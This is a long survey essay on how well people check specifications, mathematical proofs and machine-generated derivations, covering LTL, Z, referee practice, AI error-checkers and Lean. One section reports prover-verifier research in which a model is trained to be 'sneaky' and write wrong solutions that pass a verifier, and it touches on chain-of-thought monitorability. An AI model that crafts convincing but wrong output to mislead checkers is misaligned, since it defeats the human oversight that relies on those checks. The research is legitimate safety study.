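For *Formal Specification Comprehension* (2014), Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89 per cent of the questions about the meaning of symbols, 83 per cent of those about a single conditional, and 66 per cent of those about one conditional inside another. They got 63 per cent right when an operation's description didn't cover every situation, as when a rule for adding an item doesn't deal with the case where the item is already there. To answer these last questions,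 a reader has to notice what is missing, much as the capture-the-flag players had to notice a losing path that nobody had drawn.

### Would experts with better tools do better?

Most people in the capture-the-flag experiments were learning the notation that day, so their scores are a poor guide to how a trained engineer would do. The Z results suggest that the engineer would do a good deal better, at least on short problems. But the LTL researchers' answers show that trained people still make errors, and in the first capture-the-flag experiment training was associated with overconfidence. None of these experiments tested engineers on a system they already knew well.

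Better training might help people read specifications more accurately. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that bases its wrong answers on known misconceptions. If a learner picks a formula that leaves out a necessary "always", the tutor shows a trace on which that formula and the correct one give different results. After several wrong answers, it explains the learner's most likely misconception and asks more questions about it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. These figures don't show whether practice made anyone better at reading specifications.

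The capture-the-flag task was also much harder than working out what a single operator means, since participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. A computer could have done this, because "blue wins" is easy to write as a formula, and a program could then search for a permitted plan that loses. Hurley and colleagues accept this, but they used winning the game as a stand-in for wishes that are harder to state exactly, such as that a robot should "watch out for nearby cyclists". If people can write what they want as a formula, a program can do the search, and they only have to read their own requirement correctly. But for wishes that nobody has managed to formalise, a person still has to foresee what the specification allows, and the experiments suggest that people are bad at this.

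Engineers also rarely work by hand alone. Greenman and colleagues gave their participants no software that could test the meaning of a formula, and they think it might have prevented some errors. It wouldn't catch all of them. An engineer who believes that "until" allows an endless wait may build a bridge controller that can wait forever and write a specification to forbid that, using an operator she has misunderstood. If her misunderstanding affects the system and the formula in the same way, the system will satisfy the formula and the software will report no error.

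### Judging examples instead of formulas

People are much better at judging a single history, or trace, than at writing formulas. The people from the symposium got 34 per cent of their own formulas wrong but were wrong about only 8 per cent of the traces. Some newer tools therefore ask people about examples and leave the formulas to the software.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called pick. A user describes a requirement in English, and a language model proposes several formulas for it. The tool then compares the formulas two at a time, looking for a trace that one allows and the other forbids. The user says whether that trace should be allowed, and the tool uses the answers to eliminate formulas.

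The sentence about the red light shows how this works. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, give two candidate formulas:

- r ∧ F (G ¬r): the light is on at the start, and eventually goes off for good.
- ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r): the light stays off until it comes on for a single state, and then stays off for good.

A history in which the light is on, off, on again and then off forever satisfies the first formula but not the second. A history in which it is off, on once and then off forever satisfies only the second. Anyone who wants the light to be on exactly once will reject the first history and accept the second, and can therefore pick the second formula, which is the right one, without knowing what U means.

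Prasad and colleagues tried the method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL. The candidates were formulas that participants in the earlier studies had written. People had three to nine candidates to choose from and had to classify a median of 8 to 13 traces. In the experiments on pick, they found that pick worked significantly better than showing people the formulas themselves. They also argue that a tool should ask few questions, because even simple ones become tiring and people make more mistakes as the number grows.

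Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) use a similar method in their tool ARTEMIS, which chooses traces so that each answer eliminates as many candidates as possible. On five sets of real safety requirements, ARTEMIS produced translations 1.57 times as accurate as those of the best existing methods and needed up to about 11 times less manual checking.

In the drawing task of the second capture-the-flag experiment, people had to think of examples themselves, and many never thought of the one that mattered. Pick finds examples for its users, but only where the candidate formulas disagree. If every candidate allows the same dangerous behaviour, comparing them will not reveal it, and a user could answer every question correctly and still end up with a specification that allows it.

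## How reliably do mathematicians and students find errors in written proofs?

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary prose mixed with formulas, and they leave out steps they expect readers to fill in. Researchers have studied the checking of these proofs more closely than any other kind of deductive checking. Mathematics education researchers call checking a proof "validation", although engineers use that word for judging a specification.

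A reader of such a proof has to work out why each line follows from the earlier ones. Suppose a proof about a sequence of numbers moves from "each number is bigger than the last" to "so the numbers eventually pass any limit". The step relies on the unstated principle that every increasing sequence grows without limit. Researchers call such a principle a warrant. This one is false, since 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep increasing but never reach 1. Both lines might still be true of the sequence in the proof, and in that case a reader who only checks whether each line is true will miss the error.

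### Students and short proofs

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, interviewed eight undergraduates who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. The theorem was that if *n* is a positive integer and *n*² is a multiple of 3, then *n* is a multiple of 3. The undergraduates read four attempts to prove it, which earlier students had handed in as part of a test:

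- In argument A, the writer considers odd and even numbers separately, which has nothing to do with multiples of 3, and uses *n* for two different numbers in the same equation.
- Argument B is correct but awkwardly written. The writer shows that if *n* is one or two more than a multiple of 3, then *n*² is one more than a multiple of 3.
- In argument C, the writer says that *n* × *n* = 3*x* for some integer *x*, and concludes straight away that 3 divides *n*.
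- In argument D, the writer in effect assumes that *n* is a multiple of 3 and shows that *n*² is one too. This is the converse of the theorem.

On first reading, 15 of the 32 judgements were right, 8 were wrong, and in the other 9 the student was unsure. By the end of the interviews, which lasted about an hour each, students had to choose, and 26 judgements were right and 6 were wrong. If "unsure" counts as a miss, the detection rate for the three flawed arguments rose from 42 to 75 per cent. All eight students ended up accepting argument B, the valid one.

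Selden and Selden attribute much of the improvement to the interviewer, who also taught the course. She never said which arguments were correct, but her questions made students look again. One student read argument D aloud and thought it was a proof. After several questions and 30 seconds of silence, she decided it wasn't. People checking a proof alone have nobody to prompt them, so the first figure may be a better guide to what they would catch.

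The students mostly checked details. Many spent a long time on a single line in argument A that contained four mistakes, none of which affected what came after it. Only the two students who had managed to prove the theorem themselves recognised that argument D proved its converse. Others relied on whether an argument made sense to them. One liked argument D and said she could "see it better than the rest". Yet when Selden and Selden asked the students how they read proofs, the students gave descriptions that sounded thorough and competent.

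A student may reject a flawed proof without finding the flaw, so counting rejections can overstate how often students detect errors. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an experiment that Weber and Lara Alcock published in 2005, in which 13 mathematics undergraduates judged a proof with an unwarranted step. Six (46 per cent) rejected it, but only two of those six (15 per cent of the 13) gave a legitimate mathematical reason.

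### Mathematicians and the same proofs

Weber asked eight mathematicians at an American university to think aloud as they read the four arguments and up to four harder ones. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock reported on 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at a British university who read the same four arguments and two others.

Both experiments also used a flawed proof about prime numbers, called argument E here. It relies on the claim that if a number is one more than a multiple of 4, then so is at least one of its prime factors. This is false for 9, whose only prime factor is 3. The eight mathematicians in the table took part in Weber's experiment, and the other two groups took part in the later one.

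| Argument | Rejected by 8 mathematicians | Rejected by 12 mathematicians | Rejected by 18 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: muddled cases and symbols | 8 | 12 | 9 |
| B: correct but awkward | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| C: missing step | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| D: proves the converse | 8 | 12 | 7 |
| E: false claim about primes | 8 | 12 | 10 |

The mathematicians rejected arguments A, D and E in all 60 judgements. The students rejected them in 26 out of 54, about as often as they would have by guessing. However, the proofs were at most nine lines long and the researchers considered their errors clear, so the mathematicians' perfect score is weak evidence of how many errors they catch in a 50-page paper.

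Arguments B and C divided the mathematicians. If argument B is a proof, as Selden and Selden thought, then 6 of the 20 mathematicians were wrong to reject it. Some of their objections were about style. One of the six said the writer had most of the ingredients for a proof but hadn't put them in the right order.

### Missed errors and different standards

Two people can disagree about whether a proof is valid because one of them missed an error, or because they noticed the same things but differ on how much a proof has to spell out. A count of "valid" and "invalid" answers doesn't distinguish between these causes.

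In Argument C, for example, the writer goes from "3 divides *n* × *n*" to "3 divides *n*" without giving a reason. The step is correct because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The same step would fail for 4, which divides 6 × 6 but not 6.

All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed that this theorem would fill the gap, but they disagreed about whether a student could rely on it without saying so. One reasoned that the class must not have learned the theorem yet, since otherwise the exercise would be too easy to assign. Another said he couldn't decide without knowing what the class had covered. Selden and Selden had counted argument C as flawed, so by their scoring the two mathematicians who accepted it missed an error, although both knew the theorem that the step needed.

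This problem doesn't explain the students' poor results, because leaving out argument C barely changes the detection rates. Without it, Selden and Selden's students caught 6 of 16 errors on first reading and 12 of 16 at the end.

*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger experiment that tested the two explanations more directly. In it, 109 research mathematicians judged one short argument from undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. The researchers then showed those who had accepted the argument a reason that other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most didn't change their minds, which suggests that they hadn't simply overlooked a problem.

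Some mathematicians may have been reluctant to change an answer they had just given. But the difference between pure and applied mathematicians also suggests that the two groups expect different things of a proof. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity.

Formal derivations largely avoid this kind of dispute. A proof assistant would accept argument C only if the writer or the software supplied the theorem about primes, so nobody would have to judge whether the proof could omit it because the class should already know it.

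### How skilled readers check a proof

Inglis and Alcock used cameras hidden in a computer screen to record the eye movements of mathematicians and students reading proofs. The two groups took about the same time overall. The students spent 55 per cent of their time looking at formulas, compared with 45 per cent for the mathematicians, who gave more attention to the words that explain how the formulas are connected.

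Mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50 per cent more often than students, mostly between neighbouring lines. Some lines in argument E needed a warrant, a reason the reader had to supply, while others, such as definitions, didn't. Mathematicians made about 15 more back-and-forth movements where a warrant was needed than where it wasn't, and students made 5 more. So the students seemed to have some idea of where a reason was missing, but they put less effort into finding one. Training in self-explanation tries to teach readers to look for these missing reasons.

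Weber's recordings of people thinking aloud are more useful here than eye movements, which can't show what a reader is thinking. The mathematicians he recorded read 225 statements that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 immediately without comment, accepted 77 after some initial doubt, rejected 20, and couldn't decide about 6.

Weber examined how the mathematicians had settled those 77 doubts. In 15 cases they in effect constructed a small proof, in 33 they used an informal argument, and in 19 they relied on examples alone. One mathematician had to judge whether 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 8 for every even *a*. He tried *a* = 2, which gives 10, and moved on. The claim is true, but a single example can't prove it.

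Examples are better at exposing false claims, if the reader tries enough of them. The false claim in argument E fails for 9 but holds for 5, 13 and 17, so a reader who tried only those three numbers would have accepted it. The mathematicians in Weber's study seemed to choose examples using what they knew about numbers, and several said they would check differently in another field. None of them specialised in number theory, and half could not decide whether one step of a correct, published proof was valid.

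Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof before they read it closely. Several of Weber's mathematicians said that they first read through for the big picture and then went back for the details. Someone who reads this way should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians whose eye movements Inglis and Alcock tracked had on average used half of their reading time before they first looked at it. One of them said afterwards that she normally scans a proof first, although her eye movements showed that she hadn't.

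Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians may be wrong about their own habits, or may skim only longer proofs, or only proofs they want to understand rather than check. An average can also hide differences between people. If a quarter of the mathematicians had reached the last line within the first tenth of their time, and the rest after 63 per cent of it, the average would still be about half.

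Part of the disagreement may also be about what counts as skimming. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians began by identifying the type of proof, but they could often do this from the opening lines, without reading the whole proof first. When one of them saw that argument A began with odd numbers, he glanced down to check that the even numbers came later.

Who wrote a proof also affects how mathematicians check it. Six of Weber's eight mathematicians said they would not check a student's proof in the same way as a mathematician's, although Selden and Selden had supposed that mathematicians try to judge a proof independently of its author. When a step looks strange, several of them assume that a student has made a mistake, but they assume that a colleague is probably right and work harder to see why. This is sensible if colleagues make fewer mistakes, but it makes colleagues' errors more likely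 to go unnoticed.

In 1888, while preparing a prize-winning paper by Henri Poincaré for publication, Edvard Phragmén wrote that he would have called one passage a great mistake without hesitation if the author had been anyone else. A year later, after the journal had printed the paper and begun to distribute it, Poincaré admitted a critical error in his proof that the solar system is stable.

### What referees check

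Journals ask mathematicians called referees to check papers before publication. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 publishing staff, and collected 100 technical reports by referees. The interviewees said they spent about eight to ten hours on average refereeing a paper, though some had spent 50 hours or more. Because refereeing takes so much work, editors usually ask only one person to check the proofs.

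Most referees don't read every line with equal care. They look for the outline of the argument, then concentrate on the hardest steps and on anything suspicious, such as a result that seems too strong for the method. One interviewee said that he might open a 70-page paper at page 37, because he had worked on the problem and knew where the difficulty must be. Another had recently read the first part of a 34-page paper closely and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Greiffenhagen cites earlier interviews by Andersen with seven mathematicians, who also tended to check only surprising or suspicious results in detail. He also cites a survey in which only about half of 13 editors expected referees to check every detail.

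This uses a few hours efficiently but leaves the plausible parts of a paper largely unchecked. Greiffenhagen's interviewees also said that referees read well-known authors less carefully. But referees trust a well-known author mainly in that author's own area, and some authors have a reputation for making mistakes.

Referees rarely discover an error that invalidates a result. Much more often they find a gap, a step they can't follow. The author may fill it with one sentence, or the referee may realise later that the step was obvious. But a gap can also hide a real error. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz kept sending him questions, and Wiles answered them easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw, which he later repaired. Katz had missed the flaw when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof.

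Sometimes an author and a reader can't convince each other that a proof is right or wrong. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks checking a paper with a colleague. They didn't believe it was correct, but they couldn't find a mistake in it.

His evidence has two main weaknesses. Most of the editors talked about highly ranked journals, and some thought less prestigious journals did hardly any checking. The evidence is also self-reported, and Inglis and Alcock's experiment suggests that mathematicians can be wrong about how they read.

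### Errors in published papers

Nobody knows what fraction of errors referees catch, because nobody knows how many they miss, but they certainly miss some. Greiffenhagen mentions a 1935 book that listed about 500 published errors by 330 mathematicians. Granville's *Accepted proofs* discusses proofs that mathematicians accepted and later found to be flawed. Mathematicians could correct some of these because the overall plan was good enough, but others were fundamentally wrong.

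The person who finds an error after publication is usually trying to use the result, and is often the author. Important results therefore get more checking over time. Errors in papers that nobody uses may never be corrected.

AI models can now search many papers for errors. In *To Err Is Human* (December 2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker based on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine 2,500 peer-reviewed AI research papers from two leading conferences and a journal. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and invalid steps in proofs, and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, just over half of them in mathematics.

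People then examined all 316 possible mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 of the papers. They confirmed 263 of them, or 83 per cent, and judged 86 to be substantive, meaning they might change a result or mislead a reader. The other confirmed mistakes were minor, such as a typo in a formula or a reference to the wrong table.

One confirmed kind of mistake was an unwarranted step in a proof. A 2021 paper uses a function that summarises a collection of values and never gives two different collections the same summary. Its proof relies on the assumption that if two networks have the same summary, the values must belong to the same nodes. This doesn't follow, just as two school classes with the same list of exam marks needn't contain the same pupils.

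These numbers don't give an error rate for published papers in general. The checker flagged a potentially substantive mistake in 24 to 36 per cent of papers, depending on where they had appeared, and the 60 papers were a random sample of the flagged papers. The people who confirmed the mistakes had also written the study, and they saw the checker's reports before deciding, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Referees at AI conferences, who also have to assess experiments, may check proofs less carefully than referees at mathematics journals.

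The checker also missed 40 per cent of the 90 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues planted in copies of five of their own papers, including 33 per cent of the mathematical ones. So the papers it checked probably contained more mistakes than it flagged, although planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### Alessandro Masullo's draft

People have also used AI models to look for errors in much longer proofs. On 20 November 2026, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft, written without AI, in which Alessandro Masullo tried to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. This extends the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months and that Vakil posted it a year earlier than planned. The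 machine-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come out the same day.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in Masullo's proof that they found with the help of different AI models. A person would have had to read about two pages a minute to finish the whole draft in that time. Greiffenhagen's referees typically spent that long on a single ordinary paper.

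Torres, writing three days after the draft appeared, doesn't report what the problems were, whether Masullo accepted them, or whether he could repair the proof. The case is therefore evidence of how quickly people can now produce objections to a long proof, but not of how good the objections are. About one in six of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged turned out not to be mistakes, and some of the problems in Masullo's draft may also have been gaps that he could fill. The case also doesn't show that months of human reading had failed, since the draft was unfinished and Conrad may already have known about some of the problems.

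The Lean proof can't show whether the reported problems are real errors, because a theorem can be true even if a particular proof of it is wrong. Somebody still has to examine each problem, but this is much less work than refereeing 940 pages because the reader knows which step to check.

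## Can people follow derivations written by a program?

People who write proofs for other people leave out steps that readers can supply, and slow down where they expect trouble. Programs that search for derivations usually do neither. The experiments that come closest to testing how well people follow these programs' output use description logic, a family of formal languages for classifying things. Engineers use it to write ontologies, collections of statements such as "every cell is a compound", and a program called a reasoner works out what else follows. When a result is surprising, the person who wrote the ontology needs to know how it was derived.

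### A valid argument with an absurd conclusion

Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues (2020), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used an ontology with these five premises:

1. Every cell culture is a material object.
2. Every material object contains an atom.
3. Every cell culture contains a cell, and contains only cells.
4. Every cell is a compound.
5. Nothing is both an atom and a compound.

It follows that there are no cell cultures. The argument is valid, even though laboratories have many of them. Suppose there were a cell culture. By premises 1 and 2, it would contain an atom. By premise 3, everything in it is a cell, so the atom would be a cell. By premise 4, the atom would also be a compound, which premise 5 rules out.

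So at least one premise must be false of real cell cultures. It is most likely premise 3, because whoever wrote it was probably thinking of whole cells and not the atoms inside them. Someone who dismissed the argument as invalid would have no reason to look for the false premise.

The word "only" causes trouble in other arguments too. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, points out that "every A has only *r*s that are Bs" doesn't imply that every A has an *r* that is a B. For example, in the logical sense, an empty dish contains only cells, because it contains nothing that isn't a cell.

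### Proofs as trees and as text

A reasoner can explain a conclusion by listing a justification, which is a minimal set of premises that implies it. In the example, the justification contains all five premises. A reader may find each premise reasonable and still not see how they combine. A full proof adds the intermediate steps. Borgwardt and colleagues cite experiments by Horridge and colleagues on what makes a justification hard to understand, and a probabilistic model by Nguyen and colleagues of how understandable short proofs are.

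Borgwardt and colleagues showed 16 students with some knowledge of logic four proofs of surprising conclusions. They wrote the proofs by hand, imitating what automated reasoners produce. Each student saw a long and a short proof as trees of formulas, and a long and a short proof as text. The short versions merged or left out easy steps. Students rated the short proofs as easier in both formats, and in a final ranking they put short trees first and long texts last.

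These ratings show which proofs felt easy, but not how well the students understood them. The researchers excluded one participant who had called the proofs easy without understanding them. In later experiments, Alrabbaa and colleagues therefore asked questions with right and wrong answers. They also replaced the medical terms with made-up words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes," because people who disagreed with a premise sometimes stopped paying attention to the proof.

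In the largest of these experiments, 173 people recruited online had to choose correct replacements for a line of a proof, or find the mistakes in a summary of it. They averaged 2.36 out of 12. Showing the proof as a tree rather than a text, or letting people click through it step by step, made no significant difference to their scores, although they tended to rank trees as easier to understand. Another 108 people tried simpler proofs with letters instead of nonsense words, and averaged 2.30 out of 6.

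About 60 per cent of the larger group had never worked with even the simplest kind of logic, and everyone was paid the same however carefully they answered. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how trained readers would do. They were also so low that a real difference between trees and texts could easily have gone unnoticed.

People also differ in which proofs they prefer. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) describes a small study of a tool that offers several kinds of proof. In one comparison of two proofs, 60 per cent of participants found the less detailed one easier, 10 per cent preferred the more detailed one, and 30 per cent saw no difference.

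### Why machine derivations are hard to read

The argument about cell cultures is short enough to compare in Lean and in prose. Let h1 to h5 be the five premises, with h3 reduced to "every cell culture contains only cells", since the proof doesn't need the rest of it.

| Lean | The same argument in prose |
|---|---|
| `intro x hx` | Suppose *x* is a cell culture. |
| `obtain ⟨y, hxy, hy⟩ := h2 x (h1 x hx)` | Then *x* is a material object, so it contains an atom, *y*. |
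| `exact h5 y ⟨hy, h4 y (h3 x hx y hxy)⟩` | Since *x* contains only cells, *y* is a cell, and therefore a compound. But nothing is both an atom and a compound, so *x* can't exist. |

Each line of the Lean proof is a tactic, an instruction that changes the proof state. The proof state is a list of the facts available so far and the remaining goal. After the second line, the available facts include that *x* contains *y* and that *y* is an atom, and the goal is to reach a contradiction. Lean's editor can display the state at any point, but the code does not include it, so someone reading only the code has to reconstruct it.

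The third line is the hardest to read because it packs three inferences into one expression. An author who wanted to help could name the intermediate facts with "have" statements:

```
have cell : Cell y := h3 x hx y hxy
have compound : Compound y := h4 y cell
exact h5 y ⟨hy, compound⟩
```

Lean accepts either version, so a program that only has to pass the kernel's check doesn't need to write the longer one. Some tactics hide even more of the reasoning. According to *Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026), a tactic called `omega` can finish a proof without stating any new fact that a reader could inspect.

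Other derivations are hard to read because they spell out too much. Alrabbaa and colleagues describe a reasoner that derives "nothing is both a B and a C" from "nothing is both a C and a B", only to make two formulas match. This step takes up as much space as the step that produces the surprising result. A human author would skip it, and might write "here is the problem" at the point where "only cells" is combined with "contains an atom".

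A program may also prove a result in a way the reader doesn't expect. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked an AI model to translate into Lean a proof that *n*² − 1 is a multiple of 8 for every odd *n*. The original factored *n*² − 1 into (*n* + 1)(*n* − 1), but the Lean version replaced *n* with 2*k* + 1. Both methods work, but a reader who expects the factors won't find them. In longer derivations, a step may cite a lemma, an intermediate result, that the reader doesn't know, and its name in the library may give little idea of its content.

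In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) gave 23 university students a five-minute introduction to Lean's notation, then asked them to read Lean proofs of steps the students had written in ordinary mathematical prose. Twenty said that the code told them nothing useful that they hadn't already seen in English. The other three learned something, but from the comments in the code. One found that the program had verified a step only because both sides of an equation came to 0, which wasn't the reason the student had in mind. Another found that the program had used the final conclusion to prove a step on the way to it. Five minutes is too little time to learn Lean, so the result mainly shows that access to a formal proof doesn't help people who can't read the language.

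### Helping people understand a proof

A reader may understand a proof well enough to explain its plan and still miss a false step, so a method that improves readers' explanations may not increase the share of errors they find.

An old proposal from the computer scientist Leslie Lamport is to write a proof as numbered steps, each with its own smaller proof underneath, divided further where necessary. Readers can then follow the main argument and read the details of only the steps they doubt. This would suit machine derivations, because a program could keep all the detail that the kernel needs while showing people the short version that Borgwardt's students preferred.

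But showing a proof's structure doesn't guarantee that people will understand it better. Alcock and Wilkinson made videos called e-Proofs that marked which earlier statements each line depended on. Kambhamettu and colleagues note that students liked the videos but showed no measured improvement in comprehension.

Kambhamettu and colleagues' own tool lets readers try a proof on particular numbers. An AI model writes a Lean version of a human proof, and software runs it on the number the reader picks and shows the resulting values beside each step. One example is the theorem that *x*² − 1, which factors into (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1), is never prime if *x* is an integer greater than 2. If a reader picks 2, the first factor is 1 and the product is 3, which is prime. The tool marks the steps that fail, so the reader can see why the theorem excludes 2. Clicking on a statement also shows which earlier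 steps it depends on.

The researchers tested the tool on 16 computer science students. Each student studied one pair of proofs using the tool and another pair using a written proof and the Gemini chatbot, then answered questions from memory. The students scored an average of 2.59 out of 3 after using the tool and 1.67 after using the chatbot. They also wrote descriptions of the proofs, which an instructor compared without knowing which method each student had used. The instructor preferred the descriptions written after using the tool in 77.5 per cent of comparisons for one task and 90 per cent for the other.

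One reason may be that trying an example took little effort. Students looked at an average of 10.8 examples with the tool but asked the chatbot an average of 2.8 questions. Nine of the 12 students who let the researchers analyse recordings used the slider to try numbers that broke the theorem's assumptions.

The improvement didn't extend to putting scrambled steps back in order. Students placed 59 per cent correctly after using the tool and 64 per cent after using the chatbot, which was not a significant difference. All the proofs were short and correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether the tool helps people notice errors. The tool also started from proofs people had written and was designed to use Lean code that followed them closely. It would be harder to explain a derivation that a program had found by itself, with no human version to match.

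### Helping people find errors

Self-explanation training teaches readers to pause after each line and say why it follows and how it connects to what came before. Selden and Selden's students caught more errors when their interviewer prompted them in much the same way, but she knew where the errors were. A reader working alone has to ask the right question about the right line, and a machine derivation may have thousands of lines and no indication of which one to question.

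In LeanSide, a student writes a proof in ordinary mathematical language. AI models translate each step into Lean, try to prove it, and translate the result back into English. The student sees a green mark beside each verified step and an error message beside the others. Guo and colleagues used LeanSide in a linear algebra course, where 23 students submitted 137 proofs during the study sessions.

Only one of the wrong steps that the system translated faithfully got a green mark. The system mistook that step for a fact that the student was repeating, so it didn't check it. But the system mistranslated 22 of the 117 wrong steps. Often it silently fixed a small slip, such as a missing transpose (the operation that swaps a matrix's rows and columns), and Lean then verified a statement that the student hadn't made.

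Guo and colleagues showed students the English version of each translated step so that they could catch unfaithful translations. The students' judgements matched the experts' on 83 per cent of the unfaithful translations and 87 per cent of the faithful ones. Some students found their own mistakes by noticing that the system had corrected them. When students missed an unfaithful translation, it was usually because the step had a green mark and they were busy with the steps that didn't.

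The system also raised false alarms. It rejected only 4 per cent of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but a proof has many steps. Of the 56 entirely correct proofs, it marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it raised a false alarm on 27 per cent of them.

It also often failed to explain what was wrong. Experts judged that 61 of 97 error messages about individual steps identified the actual mistake. Many of the others described a small obligation inside Lean that the student had not thought of as a separate step. Even so, about 58 per cent of the students' revisions improved their proofs. There was no comparison group, and students could also consult notes and search the web, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement was due to Lean.

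### Training models to write checkable solutions

It might be better to have AI systems write clearly in the first place. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models from the GPT-4 family, which are far weaker than today's models. They first trained a model to solve school arithmetic problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

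In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many mistakes on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones.

To counter this, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model against a much smaller one, the verifier, which learned to predict whether a solution was correct. They told the large model to be either "helpful" or "sneaky", and rewarded it for solutions that the verifier accepted if they were correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role. They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

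In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three to get Shawna's age. The remaining steps followed correctly from that mistake and gave the father's age as 75.

As training went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, people judged these solutions about as well as those from before the training, although the model had become much better at arithmetic. However, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained only for correct answers, a shortfall the researchers called a legibility tax.

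This is more direct evidence about finding errors than the Explorable Proofs experiment, because people had to judge both correct and incorrect solutions. But the published comparisons use overall accuracy, which doesn't separate the detection rate from the false alarm rate. The time limit was also very short, and school arithmetic in English is much easier to read than Lean.

The same training can also make errors harder to spot. In a pilot, ten people judged the sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so they may just have been getting tired. Still, a model that learns what convinces a checker could mislead people.

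In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the legibility tax by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.0 per cent for the originals and 22.3 per cent for a model trained by a method similar to Kirchner's. The rewritten solutions also tended to be shorter and better organised. Kim and Lee used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. Their method only requires a rewritten solution to reach the same answer as the original, so the argument may be different.

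Roytburg and Sridhar (2026) found in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that the problem persists in newer models. They took 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models, gave weaker models part of each one, and measured how well they could finish the task. Reasoning from the best-performing and the most efficient models helped least. This measure also predicted how well weak models could verify reasoning about mathematics and logic, but it predicted this less well for reasoning that relied on facts. It is not yet known whether people would have the same difficulty, but in Kirchner's experiments the solutions that small models found easier to check were also easier for people.

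Researchers don't agree on what makes reasoning legible. Kirchner and colleagues call an explanation legible if a reader could understand it well enough to spot any error. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) requires only that a person can follow the reasoning, even if it is confused or wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence about how legible their models' reasoning is, but define and measure legibility differently. The solution that makes Shawna's father 75 could score highly on the 2025 paper's looser definition because it is easy to follow.

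## What happens to human checking as a derivation gets longer?

People can find every step of a derivation easy to follow and still miss an error somewhere in it, and this becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. Suppose a derivation has *n* steps, each of which is wrong with probability *e*. A reader catches a share *d* of the wrong steps and corrects them, so the chance that a given step is still wrong afterwards is e(1 − d). If errors occur independently of one another, the chance that none remains is:

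(1 − e(1 − d))^n

The table gives the chance that the derivation ends up free of errors, assuming that one step in 100 is wrong and that each reader catches 90 per cent of errors.

| Steps | Nobody checks | One reader | Two independent readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% | 37% |

Each extra reader makes up for a tenfold increase in length. With seven readers, even a derivation of 17 million steps would have a 98 per cent chance of being free of errors.

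### Shared blind spots and false alarms

Adding readers helps only if different readers miss different errors. Suppose that each reader still catches 90 per cent of all errors, but 5 per cent are ones that nobody with the readers' training would notice, like the piece of Z that every participant in Vinter's pilot study mistranslated. With two readers, the chance that 1,000 steps end up error-free is then 59 per cent instead of 90, and more readers cannot raise it above 61. If the second reader misses exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 37 per cent.

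*The error rate of algorithm analyses* (Bernstein, 2025) describes a case where two teams missed the same error. A refereed paper from 2007 gave a security proof for XCB, a disk-encryption method that became a standard in 2010. A later refereed paper reported a flaw in the proof and a way to break XCB for disk blocks of unusual lengths, but gave a new proof that XCB was secure for normal lengths. In October 2024, two papers presented fast attacks on the normal lengths too. One of these papers identified a fatal flaw in both proofs, which the second team had repeated even though they had read the first proof critically enough to find a different error.

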